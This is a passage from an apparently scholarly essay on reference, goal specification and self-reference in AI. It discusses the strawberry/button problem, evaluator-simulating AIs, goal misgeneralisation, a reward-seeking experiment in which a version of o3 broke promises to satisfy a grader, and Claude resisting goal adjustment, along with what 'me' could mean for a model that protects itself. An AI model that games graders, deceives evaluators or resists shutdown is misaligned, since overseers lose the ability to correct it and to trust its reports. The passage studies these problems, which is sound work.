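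Alikhani and colleagues explain it by the number of alternatives. Let *x*\* be the point on the table that the finger is aimed at, *D* the set of things the robot could mean, and *d*(*x*, *x*\*) the distance from a candidate *x* to that point. The distance to the nearest candidate is

θ = min *d*(*x*, *x*\*), over all *x* in *D*.

People then take the gesture to pick out every candidate with

*d*(*x*, *x*\*) ≤ θ + ε,

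where ε is the smallest difference in distance that matters to them. For a place, *D* normally includes every point on the table, so θ is 0 and the mug has to end up close to *x*\*. For an object, *D* contains only the objects on the table. If there is one mug, it wins however bad the aim.

With two mugs on the table, people tended to call the gesture ambiguous when the mugs' distances from *x*\* differed by less than about 10 centimetres. The estimate of ε comes from this result. If one mug is 20 centimetres from *x*\* and the other is 25, both qualify, but if the other is 35 centimetres away, only the closer one does.

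People's knowledge of the world also changes the set of candidates. In another test, the robot pointed at the edge of a stack of blocks, where a new block would fall off. Of 30 people, 9 accepted a picture of the block balanced on the edge, and 26 accepted one of it resting safely on top. When the experimenters said that there was no gravity in the scene, 24 accepted the picture of the block on the edge and 12 accepted the one of it on top.

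The participants were interpreting a robot on a flat screen, and a robot interpreting people might need a different value of ε. The results still count against the fixed-width cone that software for interpreting pointing often uses. Alikhani and colleagues note that such software treats everything inside the cone as a candidate, whereas people adjust their tolerance to the other objects present. *Pointing and reference reconsidered* keeps the cone as a rule of thumb for finding referents, but argues from body-tracking data and computer simulations that pointing experiments falsify the theory that a gesture supplies the referent of "this".

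### "Delete this one"

A user clearing out a folder rests the cursor on an old draft. While the user checks paper notes, a new file arrives and the list re-sorts, which puts a signed contract under the cursor. Without looking up, the user says "Delete this one," and the assistant deletes the contract.

| What fixes the referent | "This one" refers to | Did the assistant obey? |
|---|---|---|
| The gesture | the contract | yes |
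| The proximal intention ("the file under the cursor") | the contract | yes |
| The thought the user means to express | the old draft | no |
| A causal link from perception | the old draft | no |
| An intention anchored in current perception | no verdict, since the user isn't looking | no verdict |
| Intentions, which cancel out if they conflict | nothing | there was nothing to obey |
| What the audience notices | the contract | yes |

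Even the first row is open to dispute. A cursor stays where the user left it, unlike a finger, which points only while someone holds it out. The user pointed at the old draft, and then the software moved the contract into its place. A defender of the gesture theory has to decide whether the user's gesture picks out what was under the cursor when the user placed it or what was there when the user spoke.

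Hand gestures raise the same problem. In an example from Siegel, a speaker watches a ball roll into the street and says "Go pick up that ball," but he is so uncoordinated that he points 90 degrees to the right, toward another ball in a puddle. By Siegel's account, he asked for the ball in the street, although many listeners would reasonably fetch the one in the puddle.

Gaze is less reliable still, because people look at things for many reasons. Siegel also describes someone who looks straight at her keys without recognising them, points behind her and says "These are my keys." She sees the keys, but that isn't why she can refer to them. An assistant that tracked her eyes would find the right keys only by luck.

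What the instruction refers to is a separate question from what a helpful assistant should do. Even if the gesture theory is right and the assistant obeyed the instruction, it destroyed a contract that the user wanted to keep. As with misdescribed objects, whether the deletion was a referential error depends on what the user meant, whichever theory of "this" is correct. That is difficult to judge here because the user meant to delete the file under the cursor and also meant to delete the old draft.

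A reasonable test is which intention the user would give up if they learned that the two files differ. Here they would give up the intention to delete whatever is under the cursor, because they had it only as a way of deleting the draft. So the assistant would be wrong to serve this proximal intention, even though it may well fix what the words refer to.

The remoter intention doesn't always take priority. The carnival player would swap ball 58 for the winning ball, 113, but the attendant shouldn't hand it over, because the game entitles the player only to the ball he picks. An assistant should also be careful about replacing a user's choice with one it thinks would suit the user better.

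The rule that fits people's judgements always finds at least one candidate, because something is always nearest, even if the intended object has gone. An assistant that takes the nearest object as the referent therefore needs other evidence to detect a possible mistake. For example, the list may have moved just before the user spoke, or the user may have been deleting drafts and the nearest object is a contract.

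Whether to ask then depends on the stakes. In the two-box example, where a mistake lost 100 points, the robot had to be more than 99.1 per cent sure before acting without asking. If deleted files instead go to a bin and having to restore one loses the user only 5 points, with the other points unchanged, acting at once is worth 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5, where *p* is the probability that the robot has the right object. This exceeds the 9 points from asking when *p* is above 14/15, or about 93.3 per cent.

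The wording of the question matters as well. A user who is still reading the notes will say yes to "Delete this one?" but will look up if the assistant asks "Delete the signed contract?"

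## Teaching a goal by examples, and whether a wrong referent is a wrong goal

An assistant working out which file "this one" means already knows what a file is. But people who train an AI system from examples may have to teach it what kind of thing the goal is about, using only their labels. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes how such a system can end up pursuing the label instead of what people meant to label.

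### The strawberry and the button

In Arbital's example, the task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of the AI's webcam. During training, one person, User1, puts various objects on the pedestal. A second person, User2, presses a button whenever she sees what looks like a strawberry there, and each press marks a positive example. Afterwards the AI has to find or make objects of its own. The labels come from a chain of causes:

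strawberry on the pedestal → User2 sees it → User2 takes it for a strawberry → User2 presses the button

The users want the AI's goal to be about the first link in the chain, the strawberry on the pedestal, but the labels come from the last, the button press. An AI that wants a strawberry on the pedestal will fetch one. If it wants User2 to think there is a strawberry, it could use a convincing plastic one. If it wants the button pressed, it could build a small robot to press it.

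Suppose User1 shows ten objects. While a scarf is on the pedestal, User2 slips on a banana peel and hits the button by accident.

| Objects | Strawberry? | Does User2 think so? | Button pressed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 strawberries | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 tomatoes | no | no | no |
| 2 red balls | no | no | no |
| 1 scarf, with a banana peel on the floor | no | no | yes |

"It is a strawberry" and "User2 thinks it is a strawberry" each predict nine of the ten labels. "Something gets the button pressed" predicts all ten, if the AI knows about the peel and can work out what happened.

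One could defend the strawberry hypothesis by allowing each label a probability ε of being wrong. It then gives these ten labels a probability of (1 − ε)⁹ε, which is highest when ε is 1/10:

0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.039.

The button hypothesis predicts the accident as well, so it gives the labels a probability close to 1. The data therefore favour it by about 26 to 1. An AI that began by considering the strawberry hypothesis 100 times more likely, because it is simpler, would still prefer it by about 4 to 1. But ten data sets like this one, each with an accident the AI can explain, favour the button by 26¹⁰ to 1, which is more than 100 trillion to 1. A preference for simplicity gives the strawberry hypothesis a fixed head start, while the evidence against it keeps growing. (Accidents with no discoverable cause don't have this effect, because the button hypothesis can't predict them either.)

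If a plastic strawberry had fooled User2 during training, "User2 thinks it is a strawberry" would also have fitted better than "it is a strawberry". Arbital explains that a concept from late in the chain covers everything earlier that affects the button, including strawberries. A concept of strawberries can't cover what happens later. The problem may also appear late in an AI's development, because an AI that knows about fruit but not about people can't yet form the rival concepts.

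Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove related results about AI systems trained to answer questions. In their model, the evaluator rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and an AI can learn how they arise, then every AI that performs optimally under all conditions will report what the evaluator would judge, not what the AI itself believes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that selects only for performance may produce either an honest AI or one that simulates the evaluator. Similarly, without the scarf, the table's labels fit all three hypotheses equally well, so cleaning the data removes its bias towards the button but doesn't rule the button out.

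Friedl and colleagues assume that every question refers unambiguously to one variable, in a language that the AI and its developers share. So an AI could know exactly what "strawberry" means and still say whatever User2 would say.

Some evidence suggests that training on people's judgements has this effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

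Philosophers of mind face a similar puzzle about perception. When an animal sees a snake, its mental state has several causes, including the snake and the snake-shaped image on its retina, so why is the state about the snake? *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* examines Peter Schulte's answer, which relies partly on constancy mechanisms, which keep an object's apparent size or colour stable when its image on the retina changes. The paper objects that this is a narrower version of an older theory by Fred Dretske and that Schulte gives no argument for narrowing it. Constancy mechanisms could help an AI separate a strawberry from its image on the webcam, but not from User2's opinion of it, so they wouldn't solve the strawberry problem.

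### Remedies and where they fail

Arbital's most cautious remedy is to have the AI stay close to the positive examples. If User1 always bought strawberries at a certain supermarket, the AI would buy the same brand there. This excludes plastic strawberries, but also good ones from somebody's garden. It also requires a measure of similarity that takes into account where the fruit came from, since a plastic strawberry may look more like the examples than a real one.

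Another remedy is for the AI to notice that the examples are ambiguous and ask the users which concept they meant. This works only if the AI describes the alternatives. If it tests them by experiment, it will put a plastic strawberry on the pedestal, User2 will press the button, and the result will confirm that plastic strawberries count. Adding a third person with an override button doesn't solve the problem, because the AI can fool or bypass that person too.

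Designers could also forbid the AI's concept of a strawberry from referring to User2 or the button. Even then, according to Arbital, the AI may find a very complicated property of the object that amounts to a description of what fools User2. Limiting the concept's complexity might prevent this, as might an algorithm that keeps everything it learns about User2 in a separate part of its model.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training with evaluators of different quality. The model learns how good the oversight was in each case, and after training it is told to behave as it would for an ideal evaluator. In the strawberry example, User2 might sometimes glance at the object and sometimes cut it open, and the AI would know which she had done. This gives the AI evidence that better checks agree more closely with what is on the pedestal. But none of the examples comes from an ideal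 evaluator, so the AI still has to extrapolate from imperfect ones, and it could extrapolate to either "a real strawberry" or "a fake that survives cutting".

### Values about things nobody observes

Even without a fallible button, it can be hard to say what an AI should be learning about. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* starts from the fact that people care about things they never observe. Someone may want strangers she will never meet to be happy, not just to look happy. In her model of the world, their happiness is a *latent variable*, meaning something she infers or assumes but doesn't observe.

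Write *X* for the latent variables in her model, *d* for what she observes, and *u*(*X*) for how much she values a situation. She wants *u*(*X*) to be high. When she rates a situation, however, she can only report her estimate,

E[*u*(*X*) | *d*],

which is the value she expects given what she sees. An AI that tries to raise this estimate can change *d* and leave *X* alone. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People miss a genocide in a remote country unless the pictures happen to include news reports of mass graves. The AI concludes that they prefer genocides that stay out of the news.

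The AI should therefore aim at *u*(*X*) itself. But *X* is part of her model, and the AI has a different one. Wentworth's pointers problem is to determine which functions of which variables in the environment, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in her model, if any do.

Sometimes nothing in an accurate model of the world corresponds to what a person cares about. Suppose a man wants ghosts to be happy, and believing that they are isn't enough for him. An AI that used his model of the world would make bad predictions, but an AI with a better model would find nothing in it that corresponds to a ghost.

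Wentworth thinks other latent variables do correspond to something. Even an alien would probably notice trees, because examining one tree tells you a lot about the next. *Natural Latents* (2025) develops this idea mathematically, giving conditions under which one agent can be sure that its latent variables are a function of another agent's. It also shows that the result still holds when the conditions are only approximately true. The theorems are most reassuring about things like trees, but it is less clear that everything people value meets the conditions.

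Language models make part of this problem easier. In a discussion of *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, a commenter argues that a model trained on trillions of words of human writing already knows what people mean, even by "vampire" and "unicorn", so developers can specify a concept in plain English. This is a good answer to the worry that an AI won't understand the word "strawberry", but it doesn't show that training will make the AI care about strawberries instead of the button. An AI that understands the word "ghost" may also still not know what to do for someone who cares about ghosts.

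Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, separates several difficulties that people discuss under this name:

- People can't evaluate whole worlds, so somebody has to define what they would think if they could.
- Nobody can write out human values in full, so designers need a short instruction that leads an AI to learn them.
- Behaviour doesn't determine values. Stuart Armstrong showed that even an AI that prefers simple explanations can get a person's values exactly backwards.
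- The AI's model may lack the things that people care about.
- An AI that serves people's values may change those values to make them easier to satisfy.

The fourth difficulty concerns reference most directly. Demski's example is depression, which people treat as a single hidden condition, although many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI might understand all these problems in detail but have no variable for depression. If people asked it to cure depression, it shouldn't try to convince them that depression is gone, and it would do poorly if it relied on their cruder model.

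Wentworth looks for the best translation between the two models. Demski replies that there may be no good translation, and proposes that the AI use a model that people would accept as tracking what they care about. For example, a patient can trust an eminent psychiatrist's judgement of his depression more than his own. Demski wants the AI's estimate to correlate with how depressed the patient really is, with depression defined as it is in the patient's model. If designers instead rewarded the AI for agreeing with the patient's estimate, it could succeed by fooling him.

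Demski also thinks the ghost example needs more detail, since if there are no ghosts, there are no unhappy ghosts to worry about. In his version, almost everyone in a community tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and this is how they justify honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives. If they learned that ghosts don't exist, they could keep those values and drop the explanation, drop the values too, or try to work out which values they would have held anyway. They might not trust their first reaction. An AI trying to help would have to help them think it through, because they couldn't settle what to value by finding the right object.

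### When the goal's object disappears

An AI's own model of the world can change in the same way. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and whose goal refers to the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental or clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them at all. The agent is in an ontological crisis because its goal may have no definite meaning in its new *ontology*, or account of what exists.

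De Blanc's remedy is to translate states of the new model into states of the old one. The function *U* gives the value of each state in the old model, and φ maps each state *s* of the new model to a probability distribution over the old states. The agent values *s* at the average of *U*, weighted by the probabilities in φ(*s*). To find φ, a program searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that lets each model reproduce the other's predictions about actions and observations as closely as possible.

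He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places.

| Place in the new model | What φ translates it into |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | old place 1 |
| 2 | old place 2 |
| 3 | old place 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | old place 3 |
| 5 (right end) | old place 4 |

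The agent therefore goes to the new right-hand end. This seems sensible, though De Blanc allows that someone might think it should stop one step short. In the old model, "the right-hand end" and "the fourth place from the left" were the same place, so nothing in the original goal distinguished them. The translation maps the goal to the end because the agent can see when it is at an end. If the designers had wanted the agent in the fourth place because a lamp there needed repair, it would go to the wrong place.

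De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for a large model. He rejects defining the goal in terms of the agent's observations, which would avoid the problem because observations don't change with the agent's ontology. His reason is that people want changes in the world, and the agent may manipulate a signal that stands for those changes. The reward signal here plays the same role as the button in the strawberry problem.

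### Pursuing an unintended goal competently

A system can also acquire an unintended goal when every label is correct. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a trained system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

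*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training can accept an agent that pursues a proxy, a stand-in for the intended goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the two goals require different behaviour in a fraction α of the training levels. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most α from its average score. If training accepts any agent within ε of the best possible average score, and α is no larger than ε, this agent can pass.

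Their remedy is to train the agent mostly on levels where it has the most *regret*, the gap between the best possible score and its own. A mouse that always runs to the top-left corner of a maze has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so it sees more mazes like that until it learns to go to the cheese. In one experiment, standard training needed the cheese to be away from the corner in about 10 per cent of mazes, while all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1 per cent. A regret-based method can fail if such mazes are too rare for it to find and it can't create them. In a harder game with keys and chests, one of these methods did worse than standard training because it estimated the best possible score badly.

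This remedy assumes that the reward is reliable wherever the two goals differ, but User2's button isn't. She presses it for a plastic strawberry, so an AI that pursues button presses incurs no regret.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, make the same point about language models, which may learn to pursue whatever their automated grader rewards. More varied training may not help, because a model that correctly predicts the grader gets full marks everywhere. To detect such a model, they changed what it believed about the grader. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another on documents in which these preferences are reversed. (They described both parties' preferences because a model trying to please its developers might otherwise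 infer what they want from what the grader rewards.)

They then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. For a late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87 per cent of the time, and the other copy 9 per cent. The figures for an earlier version were 40 and 24 per cent. At least in this experiment, the model's behaviour came to depend more on its belief about the grader as training went on.

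### The case for calling it a wrong goal

An AI that pursues button presses can tell which object is which. Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* defines a concept as something that sorts states of the world into positive and negative instances, and a goal concept as one that describes the worlds an agent is trying to bring about. A commenter on the page asks how communicating a goal concept then differs from communicating a goal. If it doesn't, an AI whose "strawberry" concept includes plastic strawberries has a different goal from its users, rather than the same goal aimed at the wrong thing. The provisional definition of referential error requires the agent's goal to be correct, so it would exclude this case.

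One can reply that fixing on a kind of thing is different from picking out an individual. "Put a strawberry on the pedestal" is a de dicto goal, since any strawberry will do. Changing what counts as a strawberry changes what counts as success, and so changes the goal. "Destroy the batch I showed you" is about one particular batch. A robot can have that goal and still mistake another batch for the right one, and correcting the mistake doesn't change the goal. So the argument works for kinds but doesn't extend to the robot that mistook box B for box A.

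Ruth Millikan's work gives a reason to doubt this reply. In *A common structure for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds* (1998), Millikan argues that people's concepts of Mama, milk and mice work in the same way, and that a description doesn't determine what falls under any of them. In *Unicepts* (2025), she holds that names of kinds generally refer directly, as names of people do. If so, an agent could have the kind *strawberry* in mind and misidentify it, much as it might misidentify a person. Paul Bloom's commentary on the 1998 paper, *Different structures for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds* (1998), replies that even infants distinguish kinds from individuals. Millikan answers the commentaries in *With Enemies Like These, I Don't Need Friends* (1998), where she maintains that her view, properly understood, doesn't conflict with the evidence about infants. That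 seems right, since a child could tell Mama from mice even if both concepts got their referents in the same way.

*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), a forum post about the mathematics of natural latents, calls for a better treatment of this distinction. Its examples include dogs in general versus a dog called Fido, and balls in general versus a ball called Bluey. By the post's test, a concept binds to reality if it helps an agent recognise new examples and predict their properties. That is reasonable for the concept of a ball, but an agent could pass the test and still bring the wrong ball when someone asks for Bluey.

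The distinction between kinds and individuals is useful, but it probably matters less than whether the agent treats its labels as evidence about something else. Demski suggests building AI systems that treat no feedback as conclusive evidence of what people value. Suppose such an AI aims to supply whatever User2 means, treats her button presses as clues, and wrongly concludes that she means red fruit. If she says "I meant strawberries", it will bring strawberries without changing its goal. Its original mistake is about as close as an agent can come to a referential error about a kind. An AI that wants button presses would also listen to her, but only to learn when she is likely to press the button.

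If User2 asks for the strawberry that Sally picked out and the AI brings the one next to it by mistake, the AI has made a clear referential error. If the AI buys a plastic strawberry because it thinks it is real, it has a false belief about what the object is made of. It hasn't confused one strawberry with another, because it wasn't looking for a particular one. An AI that knowingly uses a plastic strawberry to get the button pressed has the wrong goal. Its behaviour suggests that the late version of o3 also has the wrong goal, and its reasoning often included an explicit choice to side with the grader.

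The game-playing agents are harder to classify. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, attribute a goal to a system if its behaviour amounts to performing some task well, whether or not it represents that goal internally. By this standard, the agent that ran past the coin had the wrong goal. But Langosco and colleagues also say that such an agent might not recognise the coin in a new place, in which case the error would be one of identification. Watching the agent run past the coin doesn't show which explanation is correct.

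In another of their experiments, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of the trials they counted. This was a mistake only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, and the training never indicated that they did. The man who cares about ghosts presents a similar difficulty, because there is no correct object for an AI to have missed.

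The most finely balanced case comes from Shah and Varma's paper. An agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot too. The paper describes the agent as having acquired the goal of following its partner, but its goal may have been to visit the spheres in the right order, and it may have mistaken the new bot for the expert. It kept following even though it could observe that it was losing points, which suggests a wrong goal. However, every partner it met in training had been an expert, so it may never have learned to tell the two apart. One test would be to put both bots in the arena and train the agent to distinguish them. If it then followed the expert, that would suggest it had mistaken one bot for the other, although the extra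 training might also have changed its goal.

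## Goals about oneself and about the people one serves

An agent can also fail to recognise itself. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each trip around the counter, but Perry never caught up with anyone. Finally he realised that he was the shopper, so he stopped searching and straightened the sack in his cart.

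Perry had believed all along, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He later came to believe something he would express as "I am making a mess", and no other way of picking him out explains why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believed "I am John Perry". "The only bearded philosopher in this store is making a mess" explains it only if he believed that he was that philosopher. Even a de re belief about himself isn't enough. If he had seen his own reflection in a mirror at the end of the aisle and taken it for another man, he could have pointed and said, truly, "He is making a mess", but he would have sped up to catch the man instead of stopping.

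Philosophers call a belief or goal about oneself as oneself *de se*. Beliefs about where one is and what time it is are similar. Perry imagines two lost campers who believe every sentence in the same guidebook but disagree about which lake is in front of them.

### Knowing everything except who one is

Perry the shopper had one false belief, which he would have put as "someone else is making a mess". Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) describes a case with no false beliefs. Two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, so neither can tell whether he is throwing manna or thunderbolts.

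Suppose somebody now orders the god on the tallest mountain to stop throwing and the other to carry on. Both gods know about the order and want to obey it. If each stops with probability *r*, the god who should stop fails to do so with probability 1 − *r*, and the god who should carry on stops with probability *r*. The expected number of gods who do the wrong thing is

(1 − *r*) + *r* = 1,

whatever *r* is. More facts about the mountains won't help, because the gods already have them all. (One of them could stop for a moment and see which mountain went quiet.)

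Lewis concludes that if a proposition is a set of possible worlds, what people believe can't always be a proposition, because both gods know which world they are in without knowing who they are. He proposes that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Someone who believes that a glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does. The god who works out who he is ascribes to himself the property of living on the tallest mountain, a property he has and the other god lacks. Lewis treats desires in the same way, so wanting to be healthy is wanting to have the property of health.

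### Whether "I" is special

The most prominent sceptics are Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*. In an earlier example of theirs, a shopper looks for Clark Kent to tell him he is making a mess, and keeps walking past Superman. The shopper stops searching on learning that Superman is Clark Kent. The example has the same structure as Perry's story but doesn't depend on the word "I", so Perry's problem may be only another version of Frege's puzzle about the morning star and the evening star. Magidor also calls it a myth that de se attitudes require changes to otherwise adequate accounts of belief and desire.

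Ninan, in *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, grants that the famous cases don't answer the sceptics, and offers a different one. A bear chases Ninan while he is walking with a friend. Both of them believe that the bear is chasing Ninan and that it will maul him unless he curls up into a ball. Both want him to escape. Ninan curls up, and his friend calls for help. This creates a conflict between two principles that many philosophers accept:

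- *Agreement*: people who agree on something believe the same content, and people who agree on how they would like things to be desire the same content.
- *Explanation*: if someone's beliefs and desires explain an act, anyone else with those beliefs and desires will do the same, other things being equal.

Together they predict that the friend will curl up too. Ninan doubts that anyone could create the same conflict without de se attitudes. The Superman example doesn't create it, since we would expect two shoppers who agree about Superman to do the same thing.

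Cappelen and Dever reply that other things are not equal. In their *action inventory model*, an agent matches its intentions against the actions it can perform. "Ninan curls up" is an action available to Ninan but not to his friend. Ninan answers that both can also perform the ordinary action of curling up, yet the friend still doesn't do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* reports another objection, from Stephan Torre. Someone might, without knowing it, have the magical power to make François duck. The action would be available to her, but she wouldn't perform it, so availability isn't enough.

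A software agent can control machines other than the one it runs on. An agent that can restart any of twenty servers may be running on one of them, and its list of available actions doesn't show which. If somebody tells it to restart the server that is running out of memory, it may identify the right server without realizing that it runs there, and shut itself down halfway through the job.

The sceptics' best example is Cappelen and Dever's robot, Robbie, whose map of the world shows him as just one more object, labelled "R". To put a book on a table, his program finds the book nearest to R, closes the gap between R and the book, and moves the arms. Robbie has no belief about which object he is, yet he gets the book onto the table. This seems right, but it works only if somebody has connected "R" to the body the program moves.

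Suppose Robbie stands 4 metres along a corridor and the book is at 10 metres. An engineer copies Robbie's program into a second robot, at 7 metres, but forgets to change the transmitter that supplies the position of R. The second robot calculates a gap of 10 − 4 = 6 metres, walks that far and ends up at 13 metres, past the book, even though its map is accurate throughout. If it checks again, R is still at 4 metres, so it walks another 6 metres. Perry made a similar mistake when he followed his own trail of sugar.

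This is a referential error by the provisional definition, because the designers meant the label "R" to stand for whichever body the program controls, and it stands for a different one. But the robot has no beliefs about who it is, true or false, so this case is harder to reduce to false belief than that of the robot that mistook one box for another.

Perry himself doesn't hold that every agent needs an inner "I". In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), he explains that he meant that some words convey information that other words for the same thing would not. A creature needs no special inner word to reach for a mug of beer it sees in front of it, because sight shows what is near that creature and reaching moves that creature's own arm. The same evolved design could therefore work in millions of animals. Robbie's program, which the engineer copied, lacked this advantage.

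### Copying a goal that contains "my"

Maria wants to protect her children, Leo and Ida. She would say "I want to protect my children." If an engineer copies this goal into a machine, the machine could end up with any of three goals:

De re: protect Leo and Ida.

De dicto: protect Maria's children, whoever they are.

De se: protect the children of whoever has this goal.

The de re and de dicto goals differ if Maria has another baby, because only the de dicto goal covers the new child. The de se goal matches Maria's own state of mind most closely, but it is useless to her because a machine has no children. The machine might do nothing, or treat the nearest equivalent, such as programs it has written, as its children.

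"Give the machine the same goal as Maria" is therefore ambiguous, and the two readings match the conflict Ninan describes. On Lewis's account, Maria wants to have the property of being someone whose children are safe. A machine with that desire wants its own children to be safe and need not care about hers. By the principle of agreement, the machine shares her desire only if it wants Leo and Ida to be safe. People who ask for an AI that shares human values usually want agreement, but copying the pattern behind a person's behaviour can instead produce an AI that wants the same things for itself.

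The risk that a machine will want for itself what people want for themselves depends on how it learns. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a system infers people's goals from what they do. If it watches a man reach for a biscuit, it should conclude that this man wants a biscuit. If it learns what people want only in order to help them, it has no reason to want a biscuit itself.

The problem arises when designers want the system to adopt the values it finds. Suppose it observes a million parents and looks for a simple rule that explains their behaviour. The rule "each parent protects his or her own children" is much shorter than a list of a million families, and it also predicts what new parents will do. It is therefore the best description of the parents, but it is the wrong goal to give the system.

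Concern for humanity is harder to identify, because everyone the system observes is human. Their behaviour fits "care about humans", "care about whatever can reason" and "care about one's own kind" about equally well. An AI that cares about its own kind might look after other AIs, and one that cares about whatever can reason might favour AIs if it judges that they reason better. There is some reason to expect the goal to be "care about one's own kind". Evolution explains why animals favour their own kind, and it would be a strange coincidence if people favoured humans for reasons unrelated to being human themselves.

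That argument explains where the concern came from, but not what it is about now. Evolution also explains why parents love their children, but many parents who learned that a hospital had swapped their baby with another would still love the child they had raised. Designers can also name humans in the goal, but a bare reference to humans leaves out people's reasons for caring about each other, which an AI would need when two people's interests conflict.

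### Which "I" a copied model could mean

"Keep me safe" is probably the self-referring goal that designers would least like to copy. For a language model, it isn't obvious what "me" would refer to. A company stores one set of *weights*, the numbers that training produced, and runs many *instances* of them at once, each handling its own conversation or task. The instances usually present the same *character*, with a name and a manner of speaking. Kaplan's rule that "I" refers to the speaker doesn't settle which of these "me" refers to, since the weights, an instance or the character could each count as the speaker.

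| Event | If "I" is the instance | If "I" is the weights | If "I" is the character |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation ends | I am gone | I continue | I continue |
| The company erases the weights and trains new ones to behave the same way | I am gone once my conversation stops | I am gone | I continue |
| The company retrains the weights to present a different character | I am gone once my conversation stops | I continue, altered | I am gone |

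A model that aimed to protect itself would resist different events depending on what it took "I" to refer to. If "I" meant the character, it could accept the loss of its weights as long as a successor behaved the same way. If "I" meant the instance, it would have a reason to prolong every conversation.

Lewis describes an insomniac who lies awake all night wondering what time it is. The man knows the date and that he is awake for hours, so he can place his whole life correctly. But on Lewis's view, a brief stage of him, such as the one at 3:49 a.m., fails to locate itself. Likewise, an instance of a model could know everything about its weights without knowing which of a thousand conversations it is in.

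Ten copies of an assistant share a list of tasks, which includes an order for copy 3 to stop. If none of them knows its own number and each stops with probability *r*, the expected number of mistakes is

(1 − *r*) + 9*r* = 1 + 8*r*.

The best they can do is all ignore the order, which leaves copy 3 running.

Shared notes are a more ordinary source of error. One copy writes "I have checked this box and I have permission to destroy it." A second copy, working at a different shelf, reads the note and takes "I" to mean itself and "this box" to mean the one in front of it. The note was true when the first copy wrote it. Perry describes a similar mistake by Rip Van Winkle, who woke after twenty years in the same state of mind and was wrong about most things, including his age. Copies could avoid the confusion by writing "Copy 4 checked box A at 10:15 on 3 June", which means the same thing whoever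 reads it. Each copy would still have to know its own number to tell which entries are about itself.

### A message about a shutdown

Researchers can also confuse words with the things they stand for. Wentworth (2023), in *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments*, discusses a conversation that seemed to show *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. The user typed "I need to shut you down to adjust your goals" and asked if that was all right. The model replied "Of course." Wentworth objects that nobody tried to shut anything down. Someone who wanted to would press a reset button or stop the program on the server, and wouldn't need the model's permission.

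A better test needs a system in which text leads to action. Wentworth considers one that writes plans in English and carries them out by calling other programs. An experimenter could give it a goal, pause it, and add "the user is trying to shut me down" to its record of observations. If it then made and carried out a plan to let the user shut it down, that would be fairly clear evidence that this system was corrigible in some sense. The test wouldn't show that other systems built on the same model were corrigible, or reveal problems that don't appear in outward behaviour.

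Wentworth calls it gullible to answer that the model is playing a character and that the character is the one who accepts the shutdown. That answer relies on the character's own account of what it would do, and assumes that the character believes whatever the user types. A narrator could instead state that the user is about to shut the assistant down and then describe what the assistant does, which would at least test the right event within the story.

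A later reviewer of the post agrees with the distinction but thinks it matters less in practice. People write "Met John, a chemist" in a diary, when strictly they met someone who *said* he was John, a chemist, and what someone says is often good evidence. The reviewer also asked two models directly, showing them a disguised summary of a 2024 experiment in which the model Claude resisted having its goals adjusted. Claude 3 Opus correctly predicted that the model in the experiment would give more harmful answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that it would not. Two answers are too few to show how reliable such predictions are. The experiment itself is better evidence about corrigibility, because Claude resisted through the answers it gave there.

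Wentworth's objection is strongest when the reply has no consequences. An agent that can run commands acts by producing text, so issuing a command to block its own shutdown would be an attempt to prevent the shutdown, while answering "Of course" would still be only a reply.

### Loyal to the wrong person

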